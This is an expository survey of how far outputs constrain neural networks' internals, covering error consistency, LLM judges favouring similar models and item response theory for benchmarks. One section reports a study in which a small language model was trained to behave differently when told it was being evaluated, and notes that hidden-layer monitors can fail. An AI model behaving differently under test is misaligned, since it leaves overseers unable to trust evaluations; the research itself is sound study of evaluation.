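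In each of the two minimum-norm classes, the training data fix the similarity between every pair of internal representations, so networks in the same class can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the whole arrangement. But the two classes usually fix different similarities. With minimum representation-norm, items are similar if they are close in the hierarchy, while with minimum weight-norm, similarity also depends on how similar the raw inputs were. Two networks that do the same task can therefore have different internal similarities even if both meet a minimum-norm constraint.

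Braun and colleagues then asked what might push a network towards the constrained classes. Doing well on new data doesn't, because a network's outputs for new inputs depend only on the product W2·W1, which the transformation with Q doesn't change. Noise in the inputs doesn't either, because although it favours a small product, and so least-squares solutions, any given product can still be split between the layers in infinitely many ways.

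Noise in the weights is different because it enters between the layers. In the example above, suppose that each of the eight weights has an independent random error of typically 0.01. Averaged over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared error of the output is 0.0001 times the sum of the squared weights, apart from a negligible term. That sum is 4 for the original network and 100 + 1 + 0.01 + 1 = 102.01 for the transformed one, so the transformed network's error is about 25 times as large. Stretching by a factor q gives a sum of q² + 1/q² + 2, which is smallest when q is 1. Rotations and reflections are the only changes that keep the sum at its minimum, and they preserve every cosine.

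Robustness to errors in the weights could explain why separately trained networks, or brains, sometimes develop similar representations. Braun and colleagues call this a bias of some learning systems, not a general principle.

The proofs cover linear networks, but similar freedom exists in ReLU networks, which set negative hidden values to zero. One can multiply the weights into a neuron by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number, add a neuron whose output nothing uses, or duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Braun and colleagues applied such changes to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and scrambled the similarities between its internal representations of the images without changing any output. As in the linear case, the altered networks generally lost accuracy faster than the original when noise was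 added to their weights, although the duplicated neurons partly averaged out the noise.

A separate experiment reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants. This result is more striking but proves less, because only the predicted labels on the training set had to stay the same. The network's confidence and its answers to new digits could change.

The freedom in internal representations also undermines the common practice of comparing networks by how well a linear regression predicts one network's activations from another's. When Braun and colleagues tried this on linear networks, the accuracy of the predictions depended more on the class of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Least-squares solutions often carry information that the task doesn't need, which helped them predict the activations of networks that computed different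 functions.

### What exactly equal probabilities fix

Many classifiers and language models end with a step that constrains their last layer much more. They compute the probability of a label y for an input x as

p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) ),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Here f(x) is the last layer's representation of the input, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is a list of M numbers that the network has learned for the label. In a language model, the labels are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

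For such models there is a positive result about identifiability, the extent to which observed behaviour determines a system's internals. If two networks with the same M assign exactly equal probabilities to every label for every input, and one of them satisfies a diversity condition, then f(x) = A·f′(x), where f′ is the second network's last layer and A is a single invertible matrix that works for all inputs. Diversity means that the input representations span all M dimensions, and that the differences between label vectors do too. This requires more than M labels, which a language model such as GPT-2 has, since its labels are its roughly 50,000 tokens.

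The proof is short.

1. Divide the probability of y by that of a reference label y₀. The sums cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. Equal probabilities give equal ratios, so this product has the same value in both networks.
3. Do this for M labels and collect the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the columns of a matrix L, with L′ for the second network. Then Lᵀ·f(x) = L′ᵀ·f′(x).
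4. Diversity lets us choose the M labels so that L can be inverted. So f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹·L′ᵀ·f′(x), and the matrix in front of f′(x) doesn't depend on x. Since the representations f(x) use all M dimensions, that matrix is invertible too.

The matrix A has the same role as Q in the opening example, so it may still stretch the last layer, and the cosines remain undetermined. The theorem preserves whatever a linear readout can recover. If some weighted sum of one network's last layer gives a bird's crest colour, some weighted sum of the other's does too. The networks may have different depths and designs, but the theorem covers only the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending it to earlier layers as an open problem.

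This proof uses the probability of every label, including the unlikely ones, so matching only the most likely label would not have been enough. Almudévar and Ortega prove a related principle for their information-based definitions. If two representations are functionally similar for one task, they are also functionally similar for any task whose answers can be computed from the first task's answers. A test that records probabilities constrains the systems more than one that records only the most likely label, because the label can be computed from the probabilities but not the reverse.

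Trained networks don't meet the premise of exact equality, even when they differ only in the random seed used for training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared such language models in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. The models' predictions first became more alike as all of them learned how common each word is, then diverged when the models began to use context, even though every model was still improving. The larger models' predictions slowly converged again. The smallest models' predictions ended about as far apart as they had begun, and on rare tokens the models' predictions ended further apart than at the start. The largest models had only 410 million parameters, so current models may agree more closely, but nothing in these results suggests that their probabilities would become equal.

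### Why nearly equal probabilities fix much less

Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models' probabilities does not give nearly the same guarantee about their internal representations as equal probabilities do. Their construction rearranges the labels, and a case with four labels and two dimensions shows how it works.

1. Put the label vectors for "cat", "dog", "car" and "ship" on a circle of radius ρ, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Represent each photograph by an arrow of length 1 that points towards its own label.
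2. Build a second network by exchanging the positions of "dog" and "car". Move the photographs along with their labels, so that every photograph still points towards its own label.
3. Both networks now give the correct label the same probability on every photograph and differ only in how they divide the remainder. Shown a cat, the first network considers "dog" more likely than "car", and the second considers "car" more likely than "dog".
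4. Increase ρ while leaving the photographs' arrows alone. The correct label takes nearly all the probability, and there is almost nothing left to disagree about.

| ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 0.9998 | 0.0011 | 12.7 |

No linear map turns one network's arrangement of photographs into the other's, however large ρ becomes. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, but the vector opposite cats is cars in the first network and dogs in the second.

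The general theorem is that such pairs exist for any KL divergence above zero, however small, as long as there are more labels than dimensions. When Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. This correlation is 1 when two sets of representations are linear transformations of each other and 0 when they have no linear relation. A corollary is that two networks can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect score on their training data and still have last layers that no linear map relates.

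The KL divergence does not capture the difference because it weights each disagreement by the label's probability. At ρ = 9, the first network gives "dog" a probability of about 1 in 8,000 for a photograph of a cat, and the second gives it about 1 in 66 million. These probabilities differ by a factor of about 8,000, but both are so small that the disagreement adds almost nothing to the divergence.

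Other distances restore a guarantee by giving such disagreements more weight. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* uses the logits, the scores f(x) · g(y) from which the network computes its probabilities, shifted so that they average zero. The logit distance d is the root-mean-square distance between the two networks' lists of logits. In the four-label example it grows as the KL divergence shrinks, as the last column of the table shows. The paper proves that

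mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (M · μ),

where μ is the variance of the first network's logits in the direction where they vary least, among the M directions available to them. If the logits are close enough, the last layers must be nearly linear transformations of each other. To use this bound, an examiner needs accurate probabilities for very unlikely answers, and most tests record only the answer that the system gave.

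A small KL divergence limits the logit distance d if no label's probability falls below some floor τ. In that case, d² is at most 4·(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. But τ can't exceed one divided by the number of labels, so the multiplier is at least about 8,500 with 100 labels and over 23 million with 50,000 tokens. With 50,000 tokens, even a divergence of one millionth would allow a squared distance of 23, so the limit has little practical value.

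The CIFAR-10 networks with the shifting truck cluster show a similar rearrangement, though nobody constructed them for the purpose. The mean canonical correlation between their last layers was 0.55. They are not an instance of the theorem, however, because their KL divergence is far from small. Nielsen and colleagues also proposed a distance based on how differences in log-probabilities vary, and the dissimilarity of the last layers can be at most 2M times that distance. For these networks the bound was about 6, which is no help because the measure of dissimilarity can't exceed 1. Having only two dimensions in the last layer probably made the rearrangement worse, since each of the ten clusters around a circle has only two neighbours, and small accidents of training can decide which ones.

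More practical evidence comes from distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* compares students trained to minimise the KL divergence with students trained to match the teacher's logits. On an artificial task with seven labels, both were 99.9% accurate, but their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On pictures of birds, the teacher's last layer also encoded attributes such as crest colour. A linear readout from the KL students recovered these attributes barely more often than chance (about 3%), even though they named the birds more accurately than the logit students did.

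So a student can match its teacher's score and still lose concepts that were easy to read in the teacher. But on both of these tasks, the logit students also ended with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the KL students did, so some of their advantage may come from imitating the teacher better overall, not specifically from getting the unlikely labels right.

### Whether training finds such solutions

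Braun and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about how a network learns, so their proof that a solution exists doesn't show that training will find it. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) agree that almost all the best solutions of a deep linear network have representations that don't match those of another network, even after allowing for rotation and scale. But they prove that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small batches of examples, favours the solutions that do match.

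They explain that training in steps of finite size acts roughly like a penalty on large gradients, the quantities used to adjust each weight. For the two-by-two example at the start, with equal random noise in the training targets, this penalty is proportional to the sum of squared weights, which also determined the damage from noisy weights. That sum is 4 for the original network and 102 for the stretched one, so training would tend to undo the stretching. For deep linear networks in general, Ziyin and Chuang prove that every layer of one network matches every layer of another up to rotation and scale, even if the networks differ in depth and width and receive their inputs in different linear codings. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports an experiment in which two deep linear networks, trained separately on differently transformed MNIST digits, came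 to match in this way.

Ziyin and Chuang show that the result fails if training proceeds in infinitely small steps, because the outcome then depends on the initial weights. It also fails if the networks learn from differently coded labels, or if each network's inputs contain relevant features that the other's lack.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, can also break the match. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that small weights fix the similarities, because those similarities depend partly on the raw inputs and so change if the inputs are coded differently. Differences in coding don't arise between two networks of the kind they studied when both receive identical inputs.

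No one has extended the proof to ordinary nonlinear networks. Ziyin and Chuang note that real models have scored only about 0.2 on a common measure of alignment, where 1 is a perfect match. There are signs that larger models are more alike internally. When Nielsen and colleagues trained small classifiers of different widths on artificial data, the wider ones had more similar last layers. The proofs establish that large internal differences are possible, but not how common they are in large trained models.

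These proofs also don't settle whether a difference matters, which depends on how the network will be used. For a user who needs only the outputs, the stretched network in the opening example is a perfect substitute for the original. It is a poor substitute for an engineer who plans to round the weights to save memory, because rounding errors act much like noise in the weights. A monitor attached to the hidden layer could fail completely. If it raised an alarm whenever the first hidden number exceeded 5, it would stay silent for all three inputs in the original network but go off for two of them in the stretched one, although both networks give the same outputs.

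### What a finite test leaves open about behaviour

The networks discussed so far have equal or nearly equal outputs on every input. A real test covers only some inputs, which leaves open how the systems behave on the rest. Under the general definition in *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, a score fails to identify a property if two agents can have the same score but differ in the property. Recording what the agents did to reach the score may then distinguish them.

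Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers a case where even a complete record doesn't help. The property is alignment, meaning whether a model follows the intended norms in every situation and not only in the tested ones. The theorem has three assumptions:

- the examiner sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations;
- a model can act differently depending on cues that go along with being tested;
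- at least two hypotheses about the model's alignment predict the same behaviour throughout the test and different behaviour elsewhere.

The test therefore can't determine which of these hypotheses is true. Because they assign the same probability to each action in each tested situation, they assign the same probability to every possible record of the test, so no analysis of the record can favour one over another.

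Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava and a bridge. In the test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails, while the other takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are scarce. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In a second set of layouts, where guardrails were present only half the time, the first agent's failure rate was 0.024% and the second's was 48.4%.

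The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. The proof doesn't need the assumption about cues, but cues make the third assumption believable even for a very large test. Without them, something else would have to explain why a model that behaves well in a million varied situations would behave differently in the next one.

A model can learn to respond to such a cue. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to give one response when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced normal use, and it made no errors on new prompts. Santos-Grueiro takes the ease of this training as evidence that a preference for simple solutions won't reliably rule out such behaviour. But because the training explicitly taught the model to switch, the result is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such behaviour.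 The switch also failed when the announcements were reworded, with the model giving the evaluation response about equally often in both settings.

The theorem also doesn't establish how likely the hypotheses are. If an examiner initially considers consistent good behaviour 99 times as likely as good behaviour that depends on guardrails, the ratio is still 99 to 1 after a perfect test result. But both hypotheses become more likely relative to all those that predicted failures. If the tested situations are a random sample of real use, and the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, then a model that doesn't fail once in 100,000 situations has, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3 in 100,000.

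An examiner can weaken the cues that a model could use to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro proves that, under the model's average behaviour in each setting, the probability of any set of actions differs between the two by at most √(2·I), where I is the information the model has about which setting it is in. If the model can't tell the settings apart at all, I is zero and so is the difference.

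OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that comes close to this. The company takes real conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has a new model write another. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of items from traditional tests. If that label captured everything the model could detect about its setting, Santos-Grueiro's formula would limit the difference in behaviour to less than one percentage point for the simulated conversations, but would set no limit for the traditional tests. A model might also detect cues that its label doesn't reflect.

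The other limitation remains, because the simulation is still finite. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and continues to use adversarial tests for rare but serious failures. The formula doesn't help with these failures either, because they hardly change the average behaviour it concerns.

A single layout without guardrails could distinguish the two lava agents, but no input can distinguish the stretched network from its original. Santos-Grueiro recommends looking inside models to distinguish hypotheses that a behavioural test can't. This could work if an examiner finds a part of the model that responds to the guardrails and shows that this part changes the route. Finding a difference between two models' internal representations is not enough, because the stretched network's representations also differ from its original's, yet the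 two networks always behave the same.

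## Comparing which questions two systems get wrong

To compare two systems' errors item by item, an examiner needs only a table with a row for each item and a column for each system, with each cell marked right or wrong. If two systems each get 90% of 1,000 items right, each makes 100 errors, and they could share anywhere from 0 to 100 of them.

The raw rate of agreement is hard to interpret, because accurate systems agree on most items just by being right. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. It applies Cohen's kappa, which social scientists and medical researchers use to measure agreement between people who rate the same cases.

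1. Observed agreement is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong.
2. Expected agreement is what chance would produce if the systems' errors were independent. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, both are right on a share p₁ · p₂ of the items and both are wrong on a share (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂), and expected agreement is the sum of the two.
3. Kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

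In the example, expected agreement is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. If the systems share 50 errors, each also gets 50 items wrong that the other gets right. They disagree on those 100 items and agree on the other 900, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

| Shared errors | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1 |

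In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give kappa a more intuitive meaning. They prove that when two systems are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the same overlap, if it answered the rest independently. With a kappa of 0.44, for example, the systems overlap as much as they would if one had copied 44% of its answers from the other.

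This interpretation fails when the accuracies differ. If one system is right on 90% of the items and the other on 60%, kappa can't exceed 0.29, even if the weaker system also misses every item the stronger one misses. If one system is perfect, kappa is 0 regardless of the other's answers. A low kappa may therefore show only that one system is more accurate than the other.

### People and vision networks

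Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and to people who saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second. The classifiers and the people all chose from 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. On a set of 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. It was also 0.07 between a person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, but 0.71 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies.

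*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) disputes part of this. It attributes the low values between people and networks at least partly to differences in accuracy, and the high values between networks to biases in the step that turns a network's activity into a label. On its own images, the average kappa was 0.23 between two networks and 0.22 between two monkeys.

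A larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images and tested 52 models on the same images. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, was the model closest to people, with an average kappa of 0.28, compared with 0.21 for ResNet-50. Greater accuracy did not always bring a model closer to people. Noisy Student was the most accurate model, at 83%, but its kappa was only 0.17.

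Klein and colleagues later calculated margins of error for the 2021 results. People were still more consistent with each other than with the models, but the margins were too wide to distinguish any model from its neighbours in the ranking. The team recommends at least 1,000 trials per system and an accuracy of around 75%, and never above 90%. The example above only just meets these limits, and its kappa of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.54.

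More recent models have come closer to people, though how close depends on the test. In *LAION-C* (2025), a newer collection of distorted images, kappa between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) returned to the 2021 images, on which people average 0.43 with each other. An open version of CLIP scored 0.28, and blurring its input raised this to 0.37. They argue that the blur resembles what the eye and the early stages of vision do to a picture that appears only briefly. The blur also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, and matching accuracy allows a higher kappa.

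The strongest result for current models comes from *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), which tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had already identified. Of these models, 34 were more accurate than the people. Four of the 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were at least as consistent with the group as two people typically were with each other (0.49). The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level. Eighty pictures are few for this measure, and pairs of people varied from 0.15 to 0.81, so the order of the leading models means little. But the large gap of 2020 has closed for at least a few models on at least one task.

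Which questions people get wrong also depends on how they are tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people and 20 models questions about pictures. When people saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, the average kappa between one person and the majority of the others was 0.37. It rose to 0.63 when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The errors of models that process the picture and the question separately overlapped most with those of people who had only a glimpse, by about as much as the models' accuracy alone would predict. Models that process the two together, especially the more accurate ones, tended to share more errors with people who had unlimited time. Kang and colleagues treat these as similarities in behaviour and draw no conclusion about mechanisms.

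### Counting the same wrong answer

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right. The classifier that mistakes bears for cats and the one that mistakes them for books would therefore count as agreeing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure for language models that treats different wrong answers as disagreement and also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. The formula for kappa stays the same, but the two quantities in it change:

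observed = average over items of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)
expected = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) · average of 1/(n − 1)

The sum runs over an item's options o, n is the number of options, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. The last factor is the chance that two wrong answers match if each model picks among the wrong options at random.

If every item has four options and each of the two systems with 50 shared errors puts all its probability on one option per item, expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. CAPA is then 0.46 if the systems choose the same wrong option on all 50 items, and 0.20 if they never do. Error consistency is 0.44 in both cases.

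Using probabilities helps with close calls. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Their top answers differ, so comparing only those answers would show complete disagreement, but CAPA's observed agreement on this item is 0.50. Observed agreement is the chance that answers drawn at random from the two models would match, so even identical models score below 1 if they are uncertain. For example, two models that both give 0.6 and 0.4 have an observed agreement of only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, although their KL divergence is zero.

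Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend using a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

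| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. But accurate models still had more errors in common after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although they knew of no public connection between the two models. Overlap this close suggests a common origin, and an examiner could find such overlap without access to the models' internals.

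Shared errors limit how accurate a vote among models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%).

### Judges that favour similar models

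Developers often use one language model to grade another, since people are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues tested whether such judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They calculated CAPA scores from the multiple-choice answers and had nine judge models mark the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

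Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because good models resemble good judges and also deserve better marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

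A judge may favour another model simply because the two make the same mistakes. Without an answer key, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues isolated this effect by using each judge's own multiple-choice answers as the key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong wherever they had made a mistake.

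If this explanation is right, giving the judge better guidance should reduce the bias. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, offers some support. Three models from different companies graded the agents against a detailed list of criteria, and none gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family. The judges' scores also correlated at 0.96 with a human expert's. But *SecRespond* checked only for favouritism towards a judge's own family, while Goel and colleagues found a preference for similar models in general. Their evidence is also only correlational. They note that establishing the cause would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, and that nobody has a good way to do this.

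Choosing a checker from another company may help less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. When both accept a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

both wrong = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p).

If each checker accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims are accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.44, that share rises to 5%. It also depends on each checker's own error rate, and a more independent checker may make more errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations to tell true claims from false ones. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered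 the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

### From shared errors to shared processing

Geirhos and colleagues warn against taking a high kappa as evidence that two systems work in the same way. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting methods that always give the same result by different steps. Similarly, the stretched linear network makes exactly the same errors as the original but has different internal representations. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary for a shared strategy, but not sufficient. Goel and colleagues cite them in support of using mistakes as a proxy for internal mechanisms, but that requires inferring shared mechanisms from shared errors, and Geirhos and colleagues support only the reverse inference.

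Shared errors may come from the items instead of the systems. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 items are photographs so dark that each system gets only half of them right, and both systems get the other 800 right. Each system scores 90%. Even if their errors on the dark photographs are independent, they will share about 50 of them, and kappa will be 0.44. Athreya and Malladi make the same point algebraically by showing that their version of kappa is a rescaled covariance between a model's right answers and how easy people find each item. CAPA reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In this example, it would be 0.29 if each item had four options and the systems chose their wrong answers at random. To remove the effect, an examiner would need a model of item difficulty.

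Wrong answer keys are worse, because they can make systems that make no mistakes appear to share errors. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 items and two systems answer all 1,000 correctly. Both score 95% and share all 50 supposed errors, so kappa is 1. CAPA would also be 1, since both systems confidently give the same "wrong" answers.

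Wrong answer keys could explain some of the trend towards more similar mistakes in more capable models. As models make fewer real errors, wrong keys account for a larger share of the answers marked incorrect. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major factor, but they didn't test the effect of wrong keys this way. Still, many of the models in these studies missed a large share of the questions, so a few wrong keys could account for only a small part of the overlap. The problem is more serious for current models that score close to 100%.

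Kappa also becomes unstable when scores are close to 100%. When two systems are each right on 90% of 1,000 items, one more shared error raises kappa by about 0.01. At 99% accuracy, each system makes only ten errors, and one more shared error raises kappa by about 0.10. A single ambiguous question could then change the conclusion.

Two systems can also get the same questions wrong because they learned from the same data. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same images, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures. On line drawings, kappa was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and 0.10 between the two ResNet-50s. On silhouettes, the two values were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.67. The researchers suggest that networks with the same training data learn the same shortcuts, which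 are features that happen to predict the label in those images. A common shortcut is a kind of shared processing, but it is weak evidence of how the systems would compare on images where the shortcut fails.

A low kappa also does not settle whether two systems use different strategies. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the input to the open version of CLIP, the same network made different errors. An examiner who compared the two sets of answers without knowing about the blur could have taken the differences as a sign of different strategies.

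In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, probing the models' internals did not reveal differences that were not apparent from their written answers. The probes' errors were at least as correlated between models as the errors in the written answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). However, the probes had all learned from labelled claims, so some of the similarity could come from those claims rather than from the models.

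Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because each has accepted the false one. The method misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

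## Linking scores through shared questions and checking that the questions work alike

Two systems may get the same questions wrong only because those questions are hard for everybody. Item response theory, which test developers use for school and university exams, allows for this by estimating each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. It can also put systems that took different tests on one scale, as long as something links the tests, such as shared questions.

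### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest version, called the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The probability of a right answer is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.50, σ(1) is 0.73, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−1) is 0.27. A test-taker therefore has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly when its difficulty equals their ability, and a 73% chance when the item is one unit easier.

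Items differ in more than difficulty. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compare the Rasch model with two richer versions:

P = σ(a · (θ − b))
P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a · (θ − b))

The discrimination, a, controls how sharply success depends on ability. When a is 1, test-takers one unit below and one unit above an item's difficulty succeed 27% and 73% of the time. When a is 3, they succeed 5% and 95% of the time. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that a test-taker with hardly any ability gets the item right. If c is 0.25, as it might be for a question with four options, the 27% in the first example rises to 45%.

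Nobody observes abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer searches for the values that make the table of right and wrong answers most probable. The method assumes that ability accounts for everything a test-taker's answers have in common. This is the mediation condition from the theorem on natural latents, with ability in place of temperature.

The assumption also gives a baseline for shared errors. In the earlier example of 200 dark photographs, the formula would give those photographs a high difficulty and so predict all 50 or so shared errors.

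### Anchors between tests

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, and so every prediction too. An ability of 1 on one test therefore can't be compared with an ability of 1 on another unless the tests share an anchor, which can be a set of items or a test-taker.

Suppose that systems A and B take a test on which every item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. A gets 50% right and B gets 73%, so their abilities are 0 and 1. B and C then take a harder test and get 27% and 50%, respectively. Since B's ability is 1, the items on this test must have a difficulty of 2, so C's ability is also 2. The formula predicts that C would get 88% on the easier test, although C never took it.

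This prediction depends entirely on B. If B is unusually weak in the subject of the harder test, the items will look harder than they are and C will look more able than it is. Shared items carry a similar risk, because they have to be equally difficult for both groups. (Researchers also use shared inputs as anchors when they compare internal representations.)

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used shared test-takers to link 38 benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Their formula treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item:

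score = σ( α · (C − D) ),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of it was empty. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the tests.

The formula leaves both the zero and the unit of the scale open. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction, and neither does adding a constant to all capabilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues therefore chose one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and its predicted score on WinoGrande is

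σ( 1 · (1.60 − 0) ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) ≈ 1 / 1.202 ≈ 83%.

GPT-5, at 2.65, has a predicted score of 93%. The two models are more than one unit apart, but WinoGrande is so easy for both that their scores differ by only ten points. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, their predicted scores would be 26% and 50%, a difference of 24 points.

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated index based on this method. Its *Methodology* explains that two models fix the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also shows why raw scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. So a model at 140 should score higher on WeirdML (39% against 25%), while a model at 150 should score higher on ARC-AGI (72% against 59%).

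According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only differences between models' values on the index are meaningful, and a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Whether equal gains are equally impressive depends on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well as σ did. The data don't show which curve is right, but the choice affects how far apart the models are.

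Even two versions of the same index can't be compared without enough anchors. A page of notes titled *Epoch AI* describes a version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic built for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Too few results connect the private benchmarks with the public ones, so a score on Anthropic's version doesn't translate directly into a score on Epoch AI's.

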